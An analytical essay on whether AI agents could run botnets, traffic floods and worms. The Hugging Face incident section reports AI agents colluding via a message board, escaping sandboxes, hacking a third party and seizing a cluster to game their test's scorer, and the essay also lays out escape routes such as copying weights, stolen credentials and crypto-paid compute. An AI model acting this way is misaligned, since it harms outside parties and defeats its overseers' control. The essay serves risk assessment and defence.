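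Thickstun also said he would find the fears more realistic if there were theoretical evidence that one of these models could copy itself to other systems. Less than three weeks later, Zhou and Freeman reported that some models had done so in a simplified setting. That answers part of his objection, but not the part about where all the copies would run.

Lee's argument holds up better. Each agent costs between $1 and $10 a day, so the price of running a thousand would not stop a serious criminal group. But the owner of the accelerators can switch them off after finding out what a customer is doing, while nobody could switch off a million cameras in separate homes.

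### A few agents and a million cameras

A botnet of AI agents might need only a few agents, although both arguments assume it needs one for every device, or at least a great many. To flood a website, somebody has to choose the target and send the order, but each device can then follow a fixed program. Such programs are tiny. WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, took up less than 4 megabytes, while DeepSeek's model is almost 200,000 times larger.

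The number of accelerators therefore depends on how many decisions the attack requires, and hardly at all on how many devices take part. Ten agents could send commands to a hundred devices or to 3 million, and could run on the two servers that the model needs anyway. At $2 per accelerator-hour, the servers would cost $768 a day, or nothing if the attacker used a stolen account.

It is less obvious what the agents would add. The supply of vulnerable devices, competition from other botnets and the risk of a takedown limit botnets more than a shortage of people to run them, since three young men were enough to build and run Mirai. Agents might help with all three limits by finding new flaws in devices, rewriting the malware when security companies learn to recognise it, and setting up new command servers at any hour. How much they would help depends mainly on how good they are at finding flaws,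 which their operator can improve without acquiring more devices.

On this reply, an AI-run botnet is still possible, but it no longer fully matches the one Amodei described. If all the decisions come from two servers, whoever finds those servers can leave the botnet without direction. Lee's leash still exists, but it is now attached to those two servers, which are a much smaller target and harder to spot. The self-copying small models that Zhou and Freeman describe would have no such weak point, but they would be much less capable.

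### Hardware that nobody is watching

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, argues that AI agents could escape their developers' control by moving to other computers. In his scenario, which Gulf News reports, an AI system that bends the rules to reach its goal contacts a company that rents out computing power and arranges to run there, where its developer can no longer turn it off. The system either pays for the service itself or runs at the expense of somebody who doesn't know it is there. From there it can break into more hardware or find money, such as Bitcoin.

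A commercial AI system would first have to copy its own weights, the files of parameters it needs to run, which the AI company keeps under guard. Sending 700 gigabytes of weights at 100 megabits per second, a typical speed for a good home connection, takes more than 15 hours, so a company that limits outgoing data has a fair chance of noticing. Inside a data centre, the copy could take minutes. Open-weight models don't face this obstacle because their weights are already available to download.

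To keep running after the move, the system would need machines, money or stolen access to keep them, a way for its copies to coordinate, and replacements whenever somebody shut part of it down. To survive for years, it would also need to improve as defences improved. A human operator can do some of this, for example by renting the first machines, but a system without an operator would have to do it all itself.

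Money may be the easier part. By the estimate above, each agent would have to earn $1 to $10 a day. Software can already buy computing time with cryptocurrency, without a bank account, although one provider that accepts such payments offers only hundreds of accelerators. Agents could earn money by working remotely. North Korean operatives have got jobs at more than 320 American companies with the help of AI tools, which wrote applications and did much of the work. But they needed people in the United States to receive their work laptops and keep them running, and an AI system with no operator would have to recruit such people or manage without them.

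RepliBench, a set of tests published in 2025 by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that agents could start machines through a cloud provider's software but could not pass checks on the customer's identity. Those agents are more than a year old, and later ones may do better with forged documents or hired helpers. Stolen credentials avoid the checks, so they are probably the most likely way for such a system to get accelerators, but their owner can revoke them at any time.

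Aguirre says that, as a result, "there's no one to turn you off". The AI company in his scenario can't, but the cloud provider can still stop the machines if it learns what they are running. He is describing a failure of detection, and a large-scale example had occurred two months before he spoke.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without normal internet access, and many of their tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents broke out through an internal service for installing software and also used it as a message board. OpenAI had built the main model involved for research and never meant to release it.

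The agents were trying to cheat on the test. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject those answers.

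The agents did not have to rent any machines. One took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base for later attacks. Fortune (2026) reports that the customer had left the program open to the internet without protection and that Modal says its own infrastructure was not compromised. Another agent collected 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public. Using these and some previously unknown flaws, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

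Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says it found no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets, and that its published software was clean. An alarm system that uses AI to sort through security records had detected the intrusion. Staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. When the company published its account on 16 July, it still didn't know whose agents had carried out the intrusion.

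By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own networks, where they eventually gained full control of a research cluster. An OpenAI alarm went off on 19 July, eleven days after the message board used in the attack appeared. The company began stopping the tests that day and realised on 20 July that Hugging Face was involved. It also locked away the research model's weights.

This bears on the computing-power objection. The agents ran on OpenAI's accelerators the whole time, so OpenAI had the control Lee describes and strong reason to use it. That control worked as soon as somebody used it, but nobody did for eleven days. An open-weight model of similar ability could presumably have done the same on rented hardware. By the estimate above, running 1,200 agents would take 24 to 240 accelerators if the model were about the size of DeepSeek's.

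Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told the Associated Press that the incident was an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. The story doesn't give his reasons, but OpenAI's own account contains several possible ones. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out the internal service, security staff opened an investigation, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume without understanding what the agents had been doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The tests also ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products, whose safeguards would have recognised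 the activity as unsafe, according to the company's technical report.

Negligence explains very well why nobody stopped the agents sooner, but less well how they got into Hugging Face, a separate company whose servers they entered partly through previously unknown flaws. Vishal Misra of Columbia University called the security of the sandboxes "extremely lax" and said the agents did exactly what they were trained to do. Even if he is right, an attacker could train or instruct agents to do the same things, and would not want to stop them.

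### Checking who rents a computer

A cloud provider could refuse attackers at sign-up by finding out who its customers are. At present, the main check is usually whether a payment card works. Companies that open a business account may also have to supply a tax number or registration details.

The US Commerce Department proposed a stricter rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. By the end of 2025 the department had not issued a final rule. The January 2021 executive order that provided the legal basis for the identity checks was still in force, but President Trump had revoked the 2023 order that provided the basis for the reporting requirement.

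The rule would probably have made fraudulent accounts more expensive, especially for attackers who open thousands of them. It would have done little about stolen credentials, because the account's real owner has already passed the checks, and nothing about American customers or foreign providers that don't resell American services. The reporting duty covered customers who train large models, which takes thousands of accelerators, but an attacker only needs to run a model someone else has trained. Running a thousand agents would take 20 to 200 accelerators, which would look like an ordinary order from a small company.

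Providers could still check customers who rent accelerators more strictly than those who rent ordinary machines. Relatively few customers rent 20 accelerators at once, so a provider could ask them for proof of identity without troubling a student who rents one small server. Checking everyone who rents a small server would catch more botnet operators, but it would also burden millions of legitimate customers, some of whom have no identity documents that a foreign company can easily verify. It would also push attackers towards hijacked household devices, which require no account.

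### Watching accounts and models

Providers also need to detect abuse that identity checks miss. They look for signs such as a sudden rise in use, a new user ordering unusual machines, or traffic that resembles an attack. This works best against people who steal time on accelerators, because a bill for thousands of dollars soon attracts the owner's attention. A hijacked small server that sends a few requests a minute may go unnoticed for months. The Modal customer's program was a similar case, because the agent needed it only as a place to work from.

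AI companies can also watch what customers do with their models, and they have sometimes caught attackers this way. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign, probably by a Chinese state group, in which agents based on its model Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the practical work against about 30 targets. Over the next ten days or so it banned the accounts and warned the victims.

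That power doesn't extend to open-weight models. Sabin reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has described attackers who switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. The safeguards still help, because these attackers end up with a somewhat weaker model and have to pay for computing power. But open models are often only months behind commercial ones, so the safeguards mostly give defenders extra time.

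Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial models, the models refused because the request contained real attack commands. Staff instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. AI companies could avoid such refusals by approving known security teams in advance, which would require checking who their customers are.

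### How long takedowns last

Household devices have no provider that can close an account, so the main remedy is a takedown. Kepner, Bernays and colleagues, a group of network researchers and engineers, describe the usual steps. Investigators identify the victims, trace the traffic back to infected devices and study the malicious program to learn how it receives orders. Then they clean up the devices they can and seize the domain names of the command servers, so that infected devices connect to the investigators instead of the criminals. The process takes months to years.

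Many takedowns have held for less time than that.

| Botnet | Takedown | Return | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | January 2021 | November 2021 | 10 months |
| Qakbot | August 2023 | December 2023 | Under 4 months |
| Danabot | May 2025 | November 2025 | 6 months |

All three infected ordinary computers, and their operators came back with new servers. Botnets made of cameras and routers have another way to recover, because the devices usually stay vulnerable after the police cut off the criminals. The authorities dismantled one such botnet, Rapper Bot, in August 2025. According to the security journalist Brian Krebs, Aisuru's operators then took over many of Rapper Bot's devices. Arresting one botnet's operators also doesn't stop others from building new ones, because Mirai's creators published their code in 2016 and people have been building botnets from it ever since.

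Proxy networks are easier to disrupt in one respect, because they have to advertise for customers. In January 2026 Google got courts to take down the websites of IPIDEA, one of the largest, and removed apps that contained its code. Google said this had cut the number of available devices by millions. But the devices stayed in people's homes, and proxy companies often resell each other's addresses, so some customers could probably get the same households' addresses from another seller.

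Zhou and Freeman's self-copying models would have no command servers for the police to seize, but a takedown might still be possible. In June 2014 the FBI and its partners cut off the operators of Gameover Zeus, a network of infected machines that passed orders to one another instead of relying on a central server. A successor appeared the next month but stayed much smaller. The operation worked because every infected machine ran the same program and followed the same rules for exchanging orders, so investigators could study one copy and apply what they learned to all the others. Investigators would lose some of that advantage against agents that rewrote their own programs.

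Kepner and colleagues think governments could act much earlier. They propose a set of observatories that would detect botnets by the patterns they make when infected devices contact their controllers for instructions, using records with disguised addresses. They estimate that a thousand servers could process ten times North America's non-video internet traffic. They acknowledge that collecting such records raises questions about surveillance, which their analysis doesn't try to settle. They also say that governments give little priority to botnets that aren't committing major fraud or wiretapping. That would include a botnet that had infected a million televisions but not yet used them, even though it would be easier to break up before it started attacking.

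## Flooding websites and networks with traffic

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, a botnet floods a website with traffic. Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million DDoS attacks aimed at networks in the third quarter of 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026). Nearly all were small and ended within ten minutes. Whether floods could make large parts of the internet unusable depends mostly on how much traffic an attacker can send compared with how much the defending networks can absorb.

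### What a flood exhausts

A volumetric flood sends more data than the target's network connection can carry. Suppose the town library's server has a connection of 1 gigabit (1,000 megabits) per second, and 5 gigabits per second arrive. The router in front of the connection has to drop four-fifths of the traffic, and it is as likely to drop a reader's request as the junk. The server may be nearly idle. The library can't fix this on its own machine, because somebody has to remove the junk before it reaches the narrow connection.

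Other equipment can fail before the connection is full. Data travels in packets, and a router does about as much work for a tiny packet as for a large one, so a flood of tiny packets can overwhelm it while using little bandwidth. Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026), which summarises a report by the security company NETSCOUT, describes attacks that overwhelmed line cards, the parts of a router that connect it to other networks. When a line card fails, customers who were not targets of the attack can also lose their connection.

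An application-layer flood exhausts a server with requests that look ordinary. A library's server, for example, can send the opening hours with almost no work, but a search of the whole catalogue keeps its database busy. If the database can handle 1,000 searches a second and 2,000 arrive, readers stop getting answers, even though the searches use only a few per cent of the connection's capacity. *Tanchun* (2026), which proposes a way to detect such floods, also describes slow attacks, in which the attacker opens many connections and holds them open until the server can accept no more.

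### How networks absorb and filter floods

Large defenders start by spreading the traffic across many data centres. With a technique called anycast, data centres in different cities announce the same internet address, and routing carries each packet to a nearby centre, so a flood from all over the world is split among them. Cloudflare used this in 2025 against a flood of 29.7 terabits per second from devices in 113 countries. It dealt with the flood in 69 seconds, according to CyberInsider's *Aisuru botnet shatters DDoS record with new 29.7 Tbps attack*.

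Each data centre then scrubs the traffic, discarding the junk and forwarding the rest. This is easy when the junk is of a type the target never uses, and it works better when the defender already knows what the target's normal traffic looks like. In May 2026 attackers twice flooded an Indian bank, at 1.72 and 1.78 terabits per second, after finding a login service that several of its apps shared. Verma (2026) reports in *How Akamai Defended an Indian Bank Against Record-Breaking DDoS Attacks* that both attacks lasted only minutes and that customers noticed nothing. Verma works for Akamai, which sells this protection, but the article also quotes the bank's head of security saying the same.

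A content delivery network can protect pages that are the same for everyone, such as opening hours and news articles, from application-layer floods by serving stored copies. Stored copies don't help with searches, logins or payments, so those are the obvious targets.

To stop these attacks, the defender has to decide which requests are genuine. *Tanchun* found that the individual devices in real attacks often send little traffic and behave much like ordinary visitors. Help Net Security notes that some of that traffic also passes through residential proxies, which make blocking by address unreliable. Defenders can instead look for coordination, such as thousands of households contacting the same site and speeding up or slowing down together.

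### A million devices at 30 megabits per second

The size of a volumetric flood is easy to estimate:

size of flood = number of devices × upload speed of each device.

One million devices that each upload 30 megabits per second therefore produce 30 terabits per second.

Real attacks suggest that 30 megabits per second per device is a reasonable figure. Microsoft measured a flood of 15.72 terabits per second from 500,000 addresses, or about 31 megabits per second from each, according to Techzine's *Aisuru botnet breaks DDoS record with 31.4 Tbps attack*. The largest publicly disclosed flood reached 31.4 terabits per second in November 2025, according to The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026), though Techzine dates it to 19 December. Cloudflare announced nothing larger in its reports on the first nine months of 2026. A million devices sending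 30 megabits per second each would roughly match the record.

Some attackers multiply their traffic by sending public servers small queries with the victim's address forged as the return address, so that the servers send much larger replies to the victim. The devices in Aisuru, one of the botnets behind the record, can't do this because the malicious program on them lacks the privileges needed to forge an address, according to NETSCOUT's *Unmasking the Swarm* (2026). Aisuru's attack traffic is therefore the number of attacking devices multiplied by the average traffic each one sends.

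Attackers would need fewer machines if each one were faster. The security company Link11, quoted in ITPro's *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (2026), points out that a camera may upload only a few megabits per second while a data-centre server can send gigabits, so a few thousand hijacked servers could easily outdo millions of household devices. This holds if the devices are slow cameras, but matching the record would take about 31,000 servers at 1 gigabit per second each, or 3,100 at 10 gigabits.

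| Target or comparison | Traffic per second | Devices at 30 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| A server or website | 100 megabits | 4 |
| Most unprotected data centres | 100 gigabits | 3,300 |
| The record flood | 31.4 terabits | 1 million |
| Cloudflare's total capacity | 500 terabits | 17 million |

The first two thresholds are estimates by Cloudflare (2026), which has a commercial interest in making websites look fragile. But it would take only 34 such devices to fill even a server's 1-gigabit connection.

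Cloudflare's stated capacity is 16 times the size of the largest recorded attack, but the real margin is smaller. Ordinary visitors use some of that capacity, and it is spread over more than 330 cities, an average of 1.5 terabits per second in each. A flood from a single country could fill the nearest data centres while others were almost unused, unless Cloudflare moved some of the traffic elsewhere.

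The attacker has a similar problem, because neighbouring households share their access provider's equipment. NETSCOUT reports that outgoing floods of more than 1 terabit per second from Aisuru's devices broke line cards inside broadband networks and disrupted service for other subscribers. A much larger botnet would probably lose a good part of its flood this way before it reached the target, and the neighbours' connections would fail too.

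Record floods are also very short. The largest lasted 35 seconds, and more than half of the attacks in the same botnet's December campaign lasted one to two minutes. No technical limit forces them to stop so soon. One reason may be that customers of DDoS-for-hire services often keep the default duration, which was 60 seconds at every service NETSCOUT reviewed. Another may be that attackers see little point in continuing once a defender has filtered the traffic.

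Some floods last much longer. The longest Mirai-type botnet attack that Cloudflare saw in the third quarter of 2026 lasted 49.7 hours. Russia's communications regulator says one attack in November lasted more than 20 days, according to Interfax's *Специалисты РКН отразили в ноябре почти 3,5 тыс. DDoS-атак* (2026), but it doesn't give that attack's size. Even a short flood can cause faults that take hours or days to fix.

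### What AI could add

AI adds little to the volume of traffic in a flood, because an agent can't make a hijacked camera upload faster. Agents could increase that volume only by hijacking more devices.

AI agents could add more to an application-layer flood. Suppose a million devices each search the library's catalogue once every ten minutes. Together they make 1,667 searches a second, which is more than the database can handle, but no single household does anything unusual. In December 2025, by contrast, Aisuru and Kimwolf sent up to 205 million requests a second, far more than any real audience would. A subtler attacker has to work out which requests take the most work to answer, make them look human, notice when the filter starts to catch them, and change them. This currently takes skilled people, but agents might do it around the clock against many sites at once.

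The attacker wouldn't need a model to compose every request. A few agents could revise the devices' instructions whenever the filter changed, which would cost far less. By DeepSeek's figures, an accelerator produces about 1,070 tokens a second. If each search took 200 tokens of reasoning, composing 1,667 searches a second would occupy about 310 accelerators, which would cost roughly $15,000 a day to rent.

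Human-verification screens are more useful against floods than against ticket resellers, because a flood needs many more passes. If the library shows every new visitor a screen and each pass costs the attacker 4 cents, as with the solver Halligan, getting a million devices through costs $40,000, twice the monthly price of the most expensive DDoS-for-hire plans that Help Net Security mentions. The free image-recognition models that beat reCAPTCHA would avoid this cost, but they took about a minute per success on a laptop, so a million successes would take a hundred laptops about a week. The drawback is that every real reader would have to pass the screen too.

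There is no independently confirmed case of an AI agent directing a traffic flood. The best-documented example of AI in these attacks is QueryAI-1.0, a chatbot that NETSCOUT found built into a DDoS-for-hire website. A customer can ask in plain language, for example, for a site to go down during European business hours. NETSCOUT says such an assistant can choose the method and timing, and suggest another approach if the attack fails, but it does not measure whether the assistant's attacks work any better. A human customer still orders each attack.

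Yewsafe, a company that sells protection against traffic floods, claims in *海外CDN服务商Yewsafe发布《2026年Q1全球DDoS攻击态势报告》* (2026) that an AI system changed its mix of attack methods 97 times in 14 minutes without human help. The announcement is hard to trust, since it gives two different counts of attacks above 1 terabit per second for the same quarter, 947 and 347. An ordinary script can also change methods seven times a minute, so the switching alone wouldn't show that AI was involved. Akamai's *Apps, APIs, and DDoS 2026* (2026) describes the year's attacks as industrialised rather than transformed by flashy new methods.

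Defenders are also experimenting with agents. *Holmes* (2026) describes one that investigates suspicious traffic and reports its conclusion with the evidence for it. Simpler software monitors the traffic at full speed and calls the agent only when something looks wrong. This division of labour makes sense because a 35-second flood may end before a language model finishes its report.

### The attack on Dyn

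The October 2016 attack on the name-lookup company Dyn is still the best example of a flood that disabled many sites by hitting one target. The first wave lasted from 7:10 to 9:20 a.m. and the second from 11:50 a.m. until about 1 p.m., according to NH Business Review's *Dyn issues analysis of ‘complex and sophisticated’ cyberattacks*. At the height of the attack, the monitoring company ThousandEyes got no answer from Dyn at about 75 per cent of its test locations worldwide. Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal's *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services* (2020) counts 178,000 affected domains.

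Dyn estimated that up to 100,000 hijacked devices took part in the attack. The number seemed far higher at first because lookup services that got no answer kept retrying, which looked like attack traffic. Tripwire reports that some outsiders put the peak at 1.2 terabits per second, but that Dyn couldn't confirm this figure. Dyn recovered by filtering the traffic, sending some of it to scrubbing services and shifting the load between its own sites.

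Defences have grown much stronger since then. In 2016, a flood of 1.2 terabits per second was close to the largest ever seen, but Cloudflare stopped 251 floods above 1 terabit per second in the third quarter of 2026. The root servers, at the top of the name-lookup system, stayed available through at least 38 significant attacks in 2025. This is only modest evidence of their strength, because the largest of those floods was 21 gigabits per second, about 1/1,500 of the record.

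Many websites still depend on a few companies. Kashaf and colleagues found that some forms of this dependence had increased slightly by 2020. *Third-party Service Dependencies and Centralization Around the World* (2021) covered the 500 most popular sites in each of many countries. Among sites that used an outside lookup company, an average of 76.5 per cent used one of just three. An attacker would need a much larger flood to repeat the Dyn outage, but a successful attack on one of the biggest companies would take down more sites.

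Website owners can protect themselves by keeping their DNS records with two providers. In *No Time for Downtime*, Haq, claffy and colleagues (2022) followed about 89,000 domains that had relied on Dyn alone. More than 85,000 of them changed nothing in the 20 days after the attack on Dyn. Owners of the most popular sites were more likely to act, and 42.9 per cent of Dyn's customers among the world's top 100 sites added a second provider or left Dyn. Some owners who changed nothing may hardly have noticed the outage, because the servers that look up addresses for users store recent answers for a while.

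### Which sites could be kept offline

A volumetric flood would probably take a site behind one of the largest defending networks offline for only minutes, if at all. The site's search and login functions are more vulnerable. A well-disguised application-layer flood could disable them until defenders found a way to tell its requests from real ones, which might take hours or days. The outage could last longer if agents adapted faster than the filters, but nobody has measured this.

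Sites with no protection are much more vulnerable. If four devices are enough to overwhelm a small site, a botnet of a million could keep 250,000 such sites offline at once, or about 300 unprotected data centres and everything hosted in them. Outages on that scale are closer to what Amodei warns of than a record flood against one well-defended company. They could continue until somebody broke up the botnet or the owners found protection.

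Cloudflare offers free flood protection, and an owner who knows how can usually move a website behind it within a day. Many small websites have nobody who knows how, however, and the inaction of some owners after the Dyn outage suggests that others wouldn't bother, though an outage of several weeks would persuade more of them than one of a few hours. A broadband provider can't protect its subscribers' connections in the same way. If the flood comes from inside its own network, it has to find the infected devices and cut them off.

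## Worms and the failure of shared services

A worm can do lasting damage because it runs its own code on each machine it reaches and may erase the files there, whereas a flood of traffic does most of its harm while it lasts. Many services can also go down together when a service they all depend on fails. These failures have mostly been accidental so far, but attackers could try to cause them.

### How a worm spreads

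A typical worm tries internet addresses until it finds a machine with a particular flaw. Suppose N machines have the flaw and I of them are already infected. At first, each infected machine infects β others per second. Later, more of its attempts reach machines that already have the worm, and only a share 1 − I/N reaches new ones. The number of infected machines therefore grows at the rate

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N).

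This is called the logistic model. If the worm starts on one machine, the solution is

I(t) = N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−βt)).

Growth is exponential at first, with a doubling time of ln 2 / β, and levels off as the worm runs out of machines.

The fastest well-documented worm is Slammer, which spread in January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected at least 75,000 machines, with the number infected doubling every 8.5 seconds at first. That initial doubling time gives β = 0.693 / 8.5, or about 0.08 per second, so each infected machine found a new victim roughly every 12 seconds.

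| Time since the first infection | Infected machines, according to the model |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 130 |
| 2 minutes | 14,000 |
| 2 minutes 18 seconds | 37,500 (half) |
| 3 minutes | 73,000 |

In reality, Slammer took up to ten minutes to infect 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines. It slowed down because its own traffic filled the connections it was spreading through. Only 75,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so each infected machine had to try about 4,700 addresses a second for the number of infections to double every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, all 75,000 together would have tried about 350 million addresses a second, but the measured peak was 55 million. The model is therefore accurate only for the start of the outbreak.

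Slammer had no destructive code, but its traffic alone disrupted cash machines and airline flights, and it spread too fast for any human defender to react in time.

The self-copying AI models that Zhou and Freeman describe would spread far more slowly, doubling over days. Going from one device to a million takes 20 doublings, which is less than three minutes at Slammer's initial speed but 40 days if each doubling takes two days. Defenders could use that time to remove infections. If they clean a share γ of the infected machines per unit of time, and cleaned machines can be reinfected, the early growth rate falls from β to β − γ, and the worm dies out once γ exceeds β. Defenders would have needed to clean each machine within 12 seconds on average to stop Slammer, but they would have 2.9 days with a worm that doubles every two days. Most people would take much longer than that to notice an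 infected television, but access providers could perhaps act in time by disconnecting the devices.

Agents might also break the model's assumption that N is constant. That assumption holds for an ordinary worm because its author chooses in advance which flaws it will use. An agent that discovered another flaw while spreading would increase N, and the worm could start growing again after it had levelled off.

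### Why large worms became rare

Major worms used to appear more than once a year. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines a list of 17 major worms that the researcher Tom Johansmeyer compiled. Fifteen date from 1999 to 2008, and the other two, WannaCry and NotPetya, are from 2017. Halstead and Righetti, who work at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, distrust the list's damage figures, such as $67 billion for the MyDoom worm, because nobody can check them. But they think the decline in the number of worms is real.

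Better defences explain much of the decline in worms. Most early worms arrived by email, and by 2004 Microsoft's filters were stopping over 90 per cent of unwanted messages. In 2003 Microsoft also began releasing patches, updates that repair flaws, on a regular schedule. The following year it changed the default settings of Windows XP so that most computers installed them, and the share of users with up-to-date software rose from 5 to 90 per cent. These defences made worms harder to write. ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million machines in 2000, had taken one person about two weeks.

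Hobbyists once released worms to show off, but criminals who want money have reason to avoid attention. In 2008 the Conficker worm infected about 10 million computers, which alarmed security companies so much that the criminals behind it never used it for a major attack.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

Both worms of 2017 relied on EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed for spying. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. EternalBlue attacked a file-sharing function in Windows and gave the attacker full control without the user having to click on anything. About 400 million machines were vulnerable before Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Many owners had still not installed the patch when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online in April.

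North Korean hackers used the EternalBlue exploit in WannaCry, a worm that appeared on 12 May 2017. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom, and it infected about 230,000 machines. It stopped encrypting new ones after seven hours because a researcher found a kill switch in its code. The worm collected only about $250,000 in ransom, but Halstead and Righetti estimate it caused roughly $1 billion in damage.

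NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian hackers broke into the maker of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80 per cent of Ukrainian companies used, and distributed the worm through the program. Inside a company's network, NotPetya used leaked NSA exploits on unpatched machines and stolen passwords on patched ones, so one unpatched machine could endanger the rest of the network. It encrypted files irreversibly. It also spread abroad through companies with Ukrainian offices, such as the shipping company Maersk, and hit companies in Russia. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at about $10 billion.

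They think modest changes to the code could have made both worms far worse. WannaCry could have lacked the kill switch, and NotPetya could have spread between networks as well as within them. They put the worst case at around $100 billion. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but even the worst case is below the hundreds of billions of dollars that Amodei warns of.

### What AI could add

Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle to another such worm is a shortage of what they call elite exploits. These require no action by the user, let the attacker run code remotely, grant at least administrator privileges, and work on more than 10 million machines.

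The events of 2017 support the argument that the exploit is the hardest part of a destructive worm to develop. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year developing EternalBlue, but two destructive worms that used it appeared within eleven weeks of its publication. Malicious programs that encrypt or erase files sell for about $1,000. The evidence isn't conclusive, because it comes from so few worms and the rest of the work wasn't trivial. Thousands of amateurs had access to EternalBlue, but states made both worms, and WannaCry still contained numerous errors.

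To estimate how much AI might add, Halstead and Righetti defined a threshold called Elite Exploit Uplift. AI would reach it if a study at the end of 2025 found that the leading models enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. They assumed that the models had no safeguards and that anyone could download them.

Their risk model divides attackers into five groups, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each group i, they multiply the probability that it can launch a destructive worm by the probability that at least one member would want to. This gives a probability pᵢ for each group, and the expected damage from the first major attack in a year is

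(1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)) × damage per attack.

For example, if moderately skilled hackers have a 25 per cent chance of being capable and an 85 per cent chance of being willing, their pᵢ is 21 per cent. At $10 billion per attack, this group adds $2.1 billion a year.

This method may understate the risk from large groups, because it treats the whole group as either capable or not. Survey respondents thought there were 10,000 to 100,000 moderately skilled hackers. If a quarter of them could write elite exploits, that would be at least 2,500 people, and the chance that one of them was also willing could be much higher than 21 per cent. Some would fail at the other steps of making a worm, though. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that including the number of attackers as a separate factor might have been better.

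Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Twenty-one people responded in July and August 2025, and 17 in December 2025 and January 2026. According to the risk model, Elite Exploit Uplift would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. When respondents estimated the risk directly, their median probability of an attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled if AI reached the threshold. Halstead and Righetti summarise the increase in risk as three- to fivefold, but they also give a range of two- to fivefold for total expected damage, which would reach tens of billions of dollars.

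Respondents disagreed most about who would release a destructive worm. The table shows the median estimated probability, for each group, that at least one member would release one within a year if able.

| Group | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Moderately skilled lone hackers | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Criminal or terrorist groups | 4% | 60% | 90% |
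| States such as North Korea or Iran | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The experts' column comes from only four people, so one different answer could change it considerably. Some of the experts had also commented on drafts of the study. Individual answers varied widely for every group. But every median for hobbyists and lone hackers, the groups whose abilities AI would increase most, is at least 85 per cent. The disagreement about states mainly affects estimates of how high the risk already is without better AI.

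The survey predates Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was much better than earlier models at writing exploits. At the time, the leading models were already good at finding flaws but weak at exploiting them. The median expert expected AI to reach the threshold in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti say both dates now look conservative. They don't think AI has reached the threshold, because Anthropic hasn't publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, but they find it hard to rule out that such a version would reach it if anyone could download it.

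Researchers at the security company Calif have shown that AI can already help build a worm. Sabin reports that their worm could take over accounts on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, read private messages and spread to the victim's contacts without a click. Taking over an account gives less control than taking over the phone, so the worm probably wouldn't count as an elite exploit. The researchers also did part of the work themselves.

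The GovAI study leaves out two kinds of worm that matter for Amodei's warning: those that build botnets and those that rewrite themselves after release. Halstead and Righetti think worms that destroy data can generally cause more damage than botnets. But they also say that agents able to rewrite a worm might cause severe harm without elite exploits, so such harm may be possible before the threshold in their study is reached.

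### Diversity and concentration

EternalBlue worked only on Windows machines. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra, the Columbia computer scientist who criticised OpenAI's sandboxes, argues more broadly that an attacker can't take over the whole internet at once because it consists of many different systems and has no central switch. In the same story, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi replies that even a partial failure could be a disaster.

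Diversity protects the internet less when many organisations depend on the same supplier. The largest recent failures give an idea of how much less.

| Failure | Cause | Reach | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty security update | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Update withdrawn after 78 minutes, but repairs took days |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Empty name-lookup record | Over 17 million user reports from more than 60 countries | About 15 hours |
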